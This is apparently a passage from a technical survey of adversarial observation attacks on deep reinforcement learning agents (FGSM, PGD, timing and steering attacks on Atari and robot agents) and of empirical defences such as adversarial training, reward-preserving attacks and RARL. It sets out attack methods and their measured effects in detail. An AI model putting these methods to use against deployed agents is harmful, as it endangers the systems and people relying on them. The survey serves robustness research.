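# Adversarial training and regularisation as empirical defences for reinforcement learning agents against l_p attacks

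## Reinforcement learning agents and small bounded attacks on what they observe

Adversarial training and regularisation are two ways of training a reinforcement learning agent to be harder to mislead. Adversarial training exposes the agent to deliberately harmful disturbances, and regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective when the agent's neural network responds too strongly to small changes in its input. Researchers developed both largely because a trained agent that plays a game or steers a simulated robot well can fail badly when someone alters its observations by amounts too small for a person to notice. Neither method by itself comes with a proof of robustness, so most of what researchers know about how well they work comes from attacking the trained agent.

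### Agents, policies and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a program, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to the next state. In the Atari game Pong, the state includes the ball and both paddles, the actions move one paddle up or down, and the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

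Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R gives the reward, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

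The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards in an episode. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows π. The Q function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that.

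Deep reinforcement learning represents these functions with neural networks. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early overview of the field's security problems, sorts the algorithms by what the network represents. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts a stochastic policy directly, weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to output a continuous action, such as the torque on a joint, and a second network, the critic, to estimate how good that action is. With any of these algorithms, the network that chooses the action takes an observation as input, so an attacker who can alter that input can influence the action.

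### Measuring the size of a perturbation

An observation attack changes what the agent sees and leaves the true state of the environment untouched. If the attacker could replace the whole screen with a different one, the problem would be trivial, so researchers cap the size of the change. They measure size with a norm from the l_p family. For a perturbation η with d components, the three common choices are:

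- l_1: the sum of the absolute changes, |η₁| + … + |η_d|
- l_2: the ordinary Euclidean length, √(η₁² + … + η_d²)
- l_∞: the largest single change, max |η_i|

The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the perturbation and normally applies separately at each step. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes l_∞ as the common choice for images and l_2 as often preferred when the input consists of physical quantities.

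A small invented case shows how differently the norms behave. Take an observation of four numbers, (0.50, 0.30, 0.70, 0.20), and suppose that the loss the attacker wants to raise changes at the rates (4, −2, 2, 1) per unit of change in each number. To compare norms at one nominal ε, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, set the l_2 budget to ε√d and the l_1 budget to εd, because those are the l_2 and l_1 sizes of a change of ε in every component. With ε = 0.1 the best perturbations are these:

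| Norm | Budget | Perturbation | What the agent sees | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 0.1 | (0.10, −0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.80, 0.30) | 0.9 |
| l_2 | 0.2 | (0.16, −0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | (0.66, 0.22, 0.78, 0.24) | 1.0 |
| l_1 | 0.4 | (0.40, 0, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.30, 0.70, 0.20) | 1.6 |

The l_∞ attacker changes every number slightly, while the l_1 attacker uses the whole budget on the one number that matters most. The order of the last column is not specific to this example. Under this scaling, every perturbation that fits the l_∞ budget also fits the l_2 budget, and every one that fits the l_2 budget also fits the l_1 budget, so at "the same ε" the best l_1 attack is never weaker than the others.

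### Gradient attacks: one step or many

Finding the worst perturbation within the budget is an optimisation problem, and the cheapest method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on input x with label y. Training follows the gradient of L with respect to the weights. The attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every input by ε in that direction:

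x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear model this is the exact optimum under an l_∞ budget. For a neural network it is an approximation, which works better the closer the network is to linear over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the damage to the number of input dimensions. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts its output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because its contributions cancel on average.

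A policy has no correct label y, since nobody tells the agent which action is right. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the trained policy is good and used the action it ranks highest as the label, so the attack pushes the network away from the action it would have taken. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q value, and this choice has zero gradient almost everywhere, so they used a softmax to turn the Q values into probabilities when computing the attack. The agent itself still chose its actions deterministically.

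Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack in this form:

x^(k+1) = Π( x^(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^(k), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point; under an l_∞ budget, it clips each component to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart many times. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, but allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence is about a classifier's loss on single images. In reinforcement learning, the loss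 is a proxy for the total reward, and the perturbation that raises the loss most at one step need not be the one that reduces the total reward most over an episode.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave observation attacks a formal model, the state-adversarial MDP or SA-MDP. It is the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), an ordinary MDP with one addition. For each true state s, the perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the attacker may show the agent. In their experiments B(s) is the l_∞ ball of radius ε around s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one member, ν(s), of that set. A single step then runs as follows:

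1. The environment is in the true state s_t.
2. The adversary shows the agent ν(s_t).
3. The agent draws an action a_t from π(· | ν(s_t)).
4. The environment draws the next state from p(· | s_t, a_t), and the reward likewise depends on s_t.

The agent chooses its action from the false state, but the environment changes from the true one, so a false observation does harm only through the action it provokes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that reads its position from GPS. If the reading is off by a few metres, the car plans a route that would be safe from the reported position and drives into a wall.

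The SA-MDP differs from a partially observable MDP, where the agent never sees the full state and fixed probabilities generate its observations. The SA-MDP adversary picks the observation that is worst for the agent's particular policy. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the adversary ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time, and proved that even then an optimal policy need not exist.

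*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policies. An attack on actions alters what the agent does after it has chosen correctly, for instance through a compromised motor. An attack on dynamics changes how the world responds, for instance by pushing the robot or altering its mass or the friction of the floor. The agent still sees the true state, but the attack has made that state worse. The corresponding model is the robust MDP, in which the adversary chooses the transition probabilities, or a two-player Markov game, in which an opponent also takes actions. Training an agent to withstand pushes does not expose it to falsified sensor readings, so results for one kind of attack cannot be assumed to hold for another without a separate test.

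Attackers can also perturb observations during training. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, considered an attacker who perturbs the frames of Pong while a DQN learns from them. The attacker wants the victim to learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacker trains a replica of the victim's network, computes small perturbations on the replica, and relies on them also working against the original. The perturbations have the same form as in an observation attack at test time, but they affect the weights the victim learns, so the damage outlasts the attack. The defences in the following sections assume that the attacker acts only after training.

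### The first demonstrations

Huang and colleagues presented their February 2017 paper as the first on adversarial examples shown to a reinforcement learning agent at test time, and later papers such as *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credit them with exposing the weakness. Their priority is debatable, because Behzadan and Munir's paper on training-time attacks appeared a month earlier and included a check that bounded perturbations could mislead a trained Pong network on 100 observations drawn from its memory. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 overview claims that this was the first test-time report. Huang and colleagues contributed a measurement of lost reward across several games and training algorithms.

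The attacked agents played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They were trained with DQN and with two methods that learn stochastic policies: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which collects experience in many parallel copies of the game. The input was a stack of four grey-scale frames of 84 × 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The adversary applied FGSM to every frame under l_∞, l_2 and l_1 budgets, scaled as in the table above.

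In many cases an l_∞ budget of only ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a camera or screen that rounds to 8 bits would erase the perturbation. The attacker therefore has to write directly to the network's numerical input. The l_1 attacks did the most damage at a given ε. On an input of 28,224 numbers, ε = 0.001 gives an l_1 budget of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. In Pong, the attack used such a budget to paint a false ball below the real one. The ranking of the norms is partly due to this scaling, because at a given ε the l_1 budget allows every change that the l_∞ budget allows, and more.

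The attack also worked without access to the victim's network. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on a separately trained agent and applied them to the victim's observations. These perturbations did less damage than a direct attack, and less still when the two agents were trained by different algorithms, but even then they lowered the score significantly in most games. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak protection. Their finding that DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others has weaker support, because they kept at most three agents for each pairing of game and algorithm, and sometimes only one, and averaged ten episodes per result.

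Undefended agents remain easy to break with the stronger attacks that came later. The next table gives results from Zhang and colleagues. Natural reward is the total per episode without an attack, and attack reward is the total under the named attack. The "best" attack is the one that leaves the lowest reward. All budgets are l_∞ and apply to pixels for the Atari games Pong and Freeway, and to normalised state vectors for the simulated robots.

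| Undefended agent | ε | Natural reward | Attack reward | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | best of five |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | best of five |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 | best of five |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 | best of five |
| DQN, Pong | 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 10-step PGD |
| DQN, Freeway | 1/255 | 34 | 0 | 10-step PGD |

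A change of one grey level per pixel lowered an agent's Pong score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, which means it lost every point.

### Why an episode is not one classification

An image classifier's mistake on one picture has no bearing on the next, but an agent's mistake changes which state comes next and may put the agent in a situation it rarely met in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory for this reason. If an attack causes a wrong action on only 1% of steps, and one wrong action is enough to crash, the agent gets through 300 steps about one time in twenty, even though 99% accuracy under attack would be a great success for a classifier.

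Many wrong actions, by contrast, have no effect on the reward. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for the steps that matter. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that an episode of L steps allows 2^L ways of choosing when to strike. That is too many to search, so they used a simple rule. At each step the attacker compares the probabilities the policy gives to its most likely and least likely actions, and strikes only when the gap exceeds a threshold, on the reasoning that a large gap means the choice matters. The perturbation then aims to make the agent take the least likely action. Across five Atari games, this attack lowered the reward as much as attacking at every step did, while perturbing a quarter of the steps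 on average.

Lin and colleagues' second attack tries to steer the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. It predicts future frames with a video model, plans a sequence of actions that would lead to that state, and perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the planned action. It reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command because the video model could not predict enemies that appear at random, so the attack was limited by its predictions rather than by the agent's robustness.

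The SA-MDP already allows the adversary to wait before attacking, because B(s) contains the true observation and the adversary can always choose to show it. However, the per-step budget ε does not limit how many steps the adversary attacks or where the resulting actions lead. FGSM or PGD applied separately to each frame does not plan across steps, so a defence that withstands it has been tested only against an adversary that looks one step ahead. A stronger test is to train the adversary itself by reinforcement learning.

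### Empirical defences and certificates

Work on image classifiers divides defences into empirical and certified ones, and the same division applies to agents. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes an empirical defence as one that seems "robust to known adversarial attacks", so researchers know its strength only from the attacks they have tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do a stated kind of harm. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) defines this for a classifier as a prediction that stays constant throughout a neighbourhood of the input. For an agent, the proof may show that an action cannot change, or that the total reward cannot fall below some value. An empirical result can be almost meaningless if the attack is weak. Random perturbations within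 the budget took only 8% off the reward of the undefended Hopper agent in the table above, so a researcher who tried nothing else would have called it robust, but the best of the five attacks took 77%. Zhang and colleagues also reported an action certification rate, the share of actions in an episode that provably no perturbation within ε can change. One of the Pong agents they trained with a regulariser kept its perfect score of 21 under ten-step PGD, but its certification rate was zero, which means that the method of proof could not rule out a successful attack on any of its actions.

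## Training on observations perturbed by gradient attacks

The most direct defence is to attack the agent while it is still learning. Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers in this way, using PGD as the attack. Every training step then contains two searches. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on an example, and the outer step changes the weights θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed example:

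min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Unlike a classifier, which trains on a fixed set of labelled images, a reinforcement learning agent has no such labels and gathers its own data. A perturbation that changes one of its actions therefore also changes which states it later learns from.

### The training loop

One step of adversarial training on observations is a step of the SA-MDP with a learning update added:

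1. In the true state s, a gradient procedure such as FGSM or PGD uses the agent's current networks to compute a perturbed observation ŝ inside B(s).
2. The agent takes an action a based on ŝ and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to s′.
3. The training program perturbs s′ in the same way and records (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′).
4. The learning algorithm updates the networks on such records, treating ŝ as an ordinary observation.

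Many versions attack only a share of the steps and leave the others clean.

A DQN stores past steps in a large replay buffer and draws a random batch from it for each update. The update moves Q(ŝ, a) towards the target r + γ max Q̂(ŝ′, a′), where Q̂ is a slightly older copy of the network. Perturbed observations therefore affect both the estimate and its target. If ŝ′ causes an error in Q̂'s estimate for the next state, the update passes that error into the value of the current state. The buffer also keeps perturbations computed against earlier weights. These may no longer be effective against the current network, so part of each batch comes from an outdated inner maximisation.

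PPO has no replay memory. It collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, uses them for a few updates and discards them, so its perturbations are always recent. Both probabilities in PPO's ratio, π_new(a | ŝ) / π_old(a | ŝ), must be conditioned on the perturbed observation ŝ rather than the original s, because the agent chose its action after seeing ŝ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that using s instead lowered performance in their own form of adversarial training.

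The two algorithms also give the attacker different gradients. With a DQN's Q values, the attacker can look for an observation that provokes a bad action. PPO learns V but not Q, so the PPO version that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020 searches for the ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). They explain that this is a poor target because V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ, while the harm comes from being in s and acting as if in ŝ. For example, if a walking robot leans slightly forward, this attack exaggerates the lean, because V is lowest when the robot seems about to fall, and the robot corrects its balance more than it needs to. An attack that minimised Q(s, π(ŝ)) could instead hide the lean, and the robot would not correct its balance at all.

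### The first attempts, 2017 and 2018

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, ran an early, small test. They trained an A3C agent to play Pong optimally, continued training it with random noise or an FGSM perturbation on every frame, then froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resistant, even to perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Kos and Song called the results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. Their map of the actions the policy chose at points around a single frame supported this caution. It was a patchwork before retraining and looked, if anything, more fragmented afterwards. Retraining had helped against FGSM without making the policy's response smooth, so other small changes to the frame could still switch the action.

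Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, reached the same idea by studying whether a DQN could recover from an attack on its training. Once the agent's performance on Breakout or Pong had about levelled off, they perturbed each observation with probability p, using FGSM at ε = 0.004, roughly one grey level. At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the score fell and then recovered. At p = 0.8 and p = 1, it did not recover before the experiment ended.

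Behzadan and Munir explained the turning point by arguing that recovery can start only once the replay buffer holds enough perturbed frames for the random batches to represent them. This explains the delay before recovery but not the failures, because perturbed frames accumulate fastest at p = 1. Something else must go wrong when the agent sees few or no clean observations. Behzadan and Munir also reported that policies trained under attack were more robust at test time. Zhang and colleagues later described the gain in Pong as a rise in score from −21 to −5, where the maximum is +21.

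Researchers working on simulated robots mostly wanted agents to cope with changes in physical parameters such as mass and friction. For this purpose, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues trained agents on falsified observations in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017, dated 2018 in later work). They reported large improvements on Cart-pole, Mountain Car, Hopper and Half Cheetah, with agents that had trained only at the default parameter values. These results concern changed dynamics and don't show how the agents respond to observation attacks.

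Pattanaik and colleagues' more lasting contribution was a better attack. Huang and colleagues had lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action, which may only move the agent to its second choice. Pattanaik and colleagues instead raised the probability of the worst action a_w, the one with the lowest Q value, by minimising −log π(a_w | ŝ). Suppose a policy gives its best, middling and worst actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attack can meet Huang's objective by changing these to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which may barely reduce the agent's reward. Pattanaik's version for continuous actions mistakenly took the gradient of Q at the perturbed state rather than the true one, so it evaluated each action as though the false observation were real. Zhang and colleagues corrected this in 2020.

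In similar work from 2017, Mandlekar and colleagues combined a weak FGSM-style attack with policy-gradient training on a few simple tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that the attack maximised a heuristic based on the size of the control signal rather than a principled measure of harm. They also objected that the evaluation compared the highest return among several agents rather than the average, even though returns varied widely between agents.

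### Two retests with stronger attacks

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues retested adversarial training with attacks that the earlier papers had not used. They trained DQN agents with perturbations of ε = 1/255 on half of the frames, then attacked them with ten-step PGD at the same budget. In Pong, the natural reward (without an attack) fell from 21 to 10, and the reward under attack was −21, the same as for an undefended agent. In Freeway, the natural reward fell from 34 to 25 and the reward under attack stayed at 0. In Bank Heist, the adversarially trained agent scored 9 under attack, while an undefended agent scored 56.

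The Pong result is much worse than the −5 credited to Behzadan and Munir, although the budgets are almost identical. The most likely reason is the ten-step attack, since Behzadan and Munir tested with single-step FGSM, but training details also differed.

For DDPG, attacking half of the training steps lowered the best-attack reward from 606 to 41 on Hopper and from 142 to 31 on Ant, but raised it slightly on Walker2d, from 790 to 837. The natural rewards and standard deviations printed for these agents are identical to those of the undefended agents in all five environments. This looks like a copying error, so the figures can't be used to judge how the training affected natural reward. Attacking every step lowered the natural reward on Hopper from 3,302 to 973.

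The PPO results need more care because the 2021 paper by the same group reports very different numbers for the same family of methods. The next table compares the 2020 and 2021 results. All budgets are l_∞, the environments are simulated robots, and each cell gives the natural reward followed by the reward under the best attack. The 2020 rows are for agents attacked on half of their training steps.

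| Retest | Environment | ε | Plain PPO | Adversarially trained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 |
| 2020 | Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 |
| 2020 | Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 |
| 2021 | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 / 636 | 2,755 / 291 |
| 2021 | Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,058 / 733 |
| 2021 | Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 / −872 | 3,469 / −672 |
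| 2021 | HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,241 / 447 |

On Hopper, both retests use the same budget and plain PPO earns the same natural reward, but the adversarially trained agent earns a natural reward of 174 in one and 2,755 in the other. The choice of test attacks cannot explain this gap, because natural reward is the reward without an attack. The 2021 tests were also harder, since they added an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, which lowered the plain agent's reward under attack from 734 to 636. The gap must therefore come from training or from which agent the researchers reported.

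In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. In 2020 they described at least 15 PPO runs per environment, but these covered plain PPO and their own regularised agents. A single unlucky run could therefore explain the figure of 174. But the 2020 paper contains six adversarially trained PPO agents, for three robots with half or all of the steps attacked, and all six collapsed. Bad luck is unlikely to explain all six, and a difference in the training attack, such as its strength or the share of steps it covered, seems more probable. The figure of 174 is therefore a poor summary of how adversarial training affects a Hopper agent.

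In both retests, the adversarially trained Hopper and Walker2d agents earned less reward under the strongest attack than plain PPO. In the 2021 retest, the adversarially trained Hopper agent kept 11% of its natural reward, while the undefended agent kept 20%. Adversarial training did help on HalfCheetah, where it raised reward under attack from −660 to 447, and it helped slightly on Ant. Both retests were run by researchers proposing rival defences, so an independent group with a reason to tune the baseline might have obtained better results from it.

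### Why the training fails

One explanation is that the training attack is too weak to prepare the agent for stronger ones. If an attack relies on a critic that has learned badly, or whose output changes sharply under small perturbations, the critic's gradient does not point towards a harmful observation. In Zhang and colleagues' results for plain PPO on Walker2d, the critic attack lowered the reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while the strongest attack reduced it by 80%. On Humanoid, the agent scored slightly higher under the critic attack than with no attack.

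The attack's weakness cannot explain why the 2020 agents lost the ability to walk. The critic attack barely affected a fully trained Walker2d agent, but an agent trained under the same attack had a natural reward of −11. An attack that barely affects a trained policy can evidently still prevent an untrained one from learning.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott et al., January 2026) attributes such failures to a lost learning signal. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing better and worse outcomes. If perturbations make every attempt fail early, the agent has nothing to compare, and it may stay in a poor region of the state space without ever experiencing a way out. For example, a Hopper agent that always falls within its first few steps collects almost no data about hopping. This explanation also fits the DQN agents that recovered when 40%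 of observations were perturbed but failed when 80% were.

A third possibility is that the attack makes the task unsolvable. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the best ordinary policy takes one action in the first state and a different one in the other two. An adversary can show the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others. The policy then chooses wrongly every time and earns zero total reward. A policy that acts at random does better, because false observations cannot affect it. Training against this adversary rewards the agent for ignoring what it sees, so a drop in natural reward may be a correct response to an overly strong attack.

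This does not seem to be what happened on Hopper. At the same ε = 0.075, one of Zhang and colleagues' agents trained with a smoothness regulariser had a natural reward of 3,523 and a reward of 1,403 under the strongest of the five attacks. A good policy therefore existed at that budget, but adversarial training did not find it. The lost learning signal is the better explanation there, though no experiment in these papers isolated it.

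### Adjusting the strength of the attack

If an agent can't learn under a strong attack and learns nothing from a weak one, a natural remedy is to vary the attack's strength during training. Two early papers, by Kos and Song and by Behzadan and Munir, use the simplest such schedule, in which the agent masters the clean game before the attacks begin.

Another option is to limit how often the attack happens. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) describes earlier work by Zongo and colleagues that does this for small drones, which must keep apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. During training, the drone receives an adversarial observation with probability R and its true observation otherwise. A formula based on the gradient of the value function gives the perturbation directly, which avoids the instability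 of training a second network as the attacker.

Curriculum methods tie the strength of the attack to the agent's progress. Schott and colleagues' survey describes A2P-SAC, a 2024 method that strengthens the attacker when the agent is doing well and weakens it when training becomes unstable. SC-RARL, from 2018, instead penalises the adversary for large disturbances. In PAIRED, from 2020, a teacher proposes environments in which one agent does much better than another, which tends to keep the tasks difficult but possible. These three methods disturb actions, dynamics or whole environments, so their results do not carry over directly to attacks on observations. They also set one level of difficulty for a whole episode or phase of training, or discourage large disturbances in general, without accounting for how much disturbance the agent can tolerate in its current state.

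Schott and colleagues use the example of a narrow bridge to show why a single attack budget doesn't suit every state. On open ground, the agent will recover even if an attacker hides nearly everything from it, because nearby states lead to similar futures. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, even with unlimited training. If another route is nearly as good, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge, which it can do by training against attacks near the approach. If the bridge is the only way across, the attack has to be weak there or the agent will never reach the other side.

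### Reward-preserving attacks

Their solution is to limit the damage an attack may do instead of its size. Let N be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from action a in state s without an attack, and let W be the highest that any policy can achieve under the worst attack in the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving at (s, a) if some policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

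W + α(N − W)

If N = 100 and W = 20, then α = 0.6 requires that the best policy could still achieve a return of 68 under attack. At α = 0 every attack within the budget qualifies, and at α = 1 only attacks that do not reduce a well-adapted policy's return qualify. The current agent may lose far more return than the best policy would, and it learns from this loss.

The value of α also determines when the agent should give up a risky route for a safe one. If the worst allowed attack brings each option down to its threshold, (1 − α)W + αN, the safe option wins when its advantage in W is more than α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage in N. At α = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions must gain more than 15 in the worst case. At α = 0.3 it need gain only a little over 4. If the budget is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, W is the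 same for every option. The agent can then learn to recover from perturbations, but it has no reason to choose safer routes.

Schott and colleagues illustrated this in a grid world with a single rewarded goal and cells that end the episode with a penalty. An agent that planned against the worst case was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while an agent that planned with α = 0.3 reached the goal. The attacks in this example changed the agent's movements rather than its observations.

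In a deep network nobody knows N, W or the best adapted policy, so the practical method estimates them. It separates the direction of the perturbation from its magnitude η. For the direction, the main experiments use the gradient of a critic, passed back through the policy to the observation, with the critic itself evaluated at the true observation. This is the corrected form of Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, taken in a single step under an l_2 budget. A second learned critic chooses the magnitude:

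1. The magnitude critic estimates the return that would follow if the attacker used η now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards. It does this for 40 candidate values of η, from the full budget down towards zero.
2. A separate network estimates the return with no attack and with the full budget at every step. These estimates replace N and W in the threshold.
3. The program finds η*, the largest candidate whose estimated return stays above the threshold.
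4. It draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution that puts 99% of its mass below η*.
5. The agent acts on the perturbed observation, and the agent and the magnitude critic both learn from the result.

All the estimates use a lagging copy of the agent in place of the best adapted policy. The method therefore preserves a share of the return that a recent version of the agent could achieve, and the formal definition holds only approximately.

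Schott and colleagues experimented on HalfCheetah with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic for continuous actions. They trained an agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then fine-tuned it for 30 million steps under attack, using three random seeds per setting. The best results came with a budget of 0.3, occasional draws of up to 0.5, and α = 0.6. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 all performed well across test magnitudes from 0 to 0.2. Agents fine-tuned at one constant magnitude did well at that magnitude but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. This conflicts with Kos and Song's early finding that robustness carried over between magnitudes, although the tasks and algorithms are very different. Drawing the magnitude uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but the reward-preserving agent achieved higher returns without attack and at every tested magnitude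 of the main gradient attack. Under the other two test attacks, some specialised agents slightly outperformed it at particular magnitudes.

It is less clear that adapting to the state produced this advantage. An exponential distribution with 99% of its mass below η* has a mean of about 0.22η*. Even when the critic sets η* to its maximum of 0.3, the average perturbation is about 0.065, so the agent trains on many weak attacks and a few strong ones. Neither the constant nor the uniform baseline has this mix. A baseline that drew from a fixed exponential distribution, with no magnitude critic, would separate the effect of the mix from the effect of adapting to the state.

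The test attacks were also mild compared with those in the 2021 retest. They were two single-step gradient attacks and random noise, and none used an adversary trained to lower the reward over a whole episode. An l_2 budget of 0.2, spread evenly over HalfCheetah's 17 observed numbers, changes each by about 0.05, while the 2021 tests allowed changes of up to 0.15 to every normalised number. The two sets of tests can't be compared directly because their scaling and algorithms differ, so reward-preserving training has not been tested against the attacks that defeated the older methods.

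## Training against an adversary that acts on the environment or on the agent's actions

Another group of defences trains the agent against an attacker that disturbs the simulated world rather than the agent's observations. The attacker is usually a reinforcement learning agent itself, so it can plan over a whole episode. Researchers developed this training mainly for robots that learn in a simulator and then have to cope with masses and friction that differ from the simulated ones.

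### From robust control to a game between two agents

The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance rather than the average one. If a simulator assumes that a pendulum weighs 1 kg and the real one weighs 3 kg, the real pendulum moves as if an unknown force were acting on the simulated one. That force depends on what the pendulum is doing, so random noise is a poor model of it. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 with a journal version in 2005, therefore trained two learners together. An actor chooses the control u to maximise the following reward, and a disturber chooses a force w to minimise it:

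q = r(x, u) + κ²‖w‖²

The second term penalises the disturber for using large forces. A smaller κ reduces this penalty, and if κ is too small the game has no solution.

Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller to swing up a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they raised these values to 3 kg and 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded, but a standard one failed. Under the original conditions, the standard controller needed fewer swings.

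Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning under the name RARL. The agent they want to make robust, the protagonist, has policy μ and chooses action a. The adversary has policy ν and chooses b, a set of forces on chosen points of the robot's body. The next state depends on both choices, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, which makes the game zero-sum:

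max_μ min_ν E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t, b_t) ], with a_t ~ μ(s_t) and b_t ~ ν(s_t)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Computing it exactly is too expensive for continuous actions, so RARL approaches it by training the players in turn:

1. Give both policies random initial weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both players acting, and update the protagonist for several rounds with TRPO.
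3. Hold the protagonist fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary in the same way on the negated rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 500 times for most robots.

The adversary's maximum force limits the attack, as ε does in an observation attack. The adversary pushes the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Without disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for plain TRPO, and 5,854 on Walker2d, against 5,418. On Hopper and Swimmer it scored about 1% less than TRPO. They then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, and the RARL policies kept more of their reward than the TRPO policies. This test favours RARL because its agents had trained against forces at the same points. Pinto and colleagues also varied torso mass and friction, which is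 a more demanding test because no adversary had produced those changes in training. They published these results only as graphs, which show RARL ahead for most combinations of mass and friction.

### Disturbing the action itself

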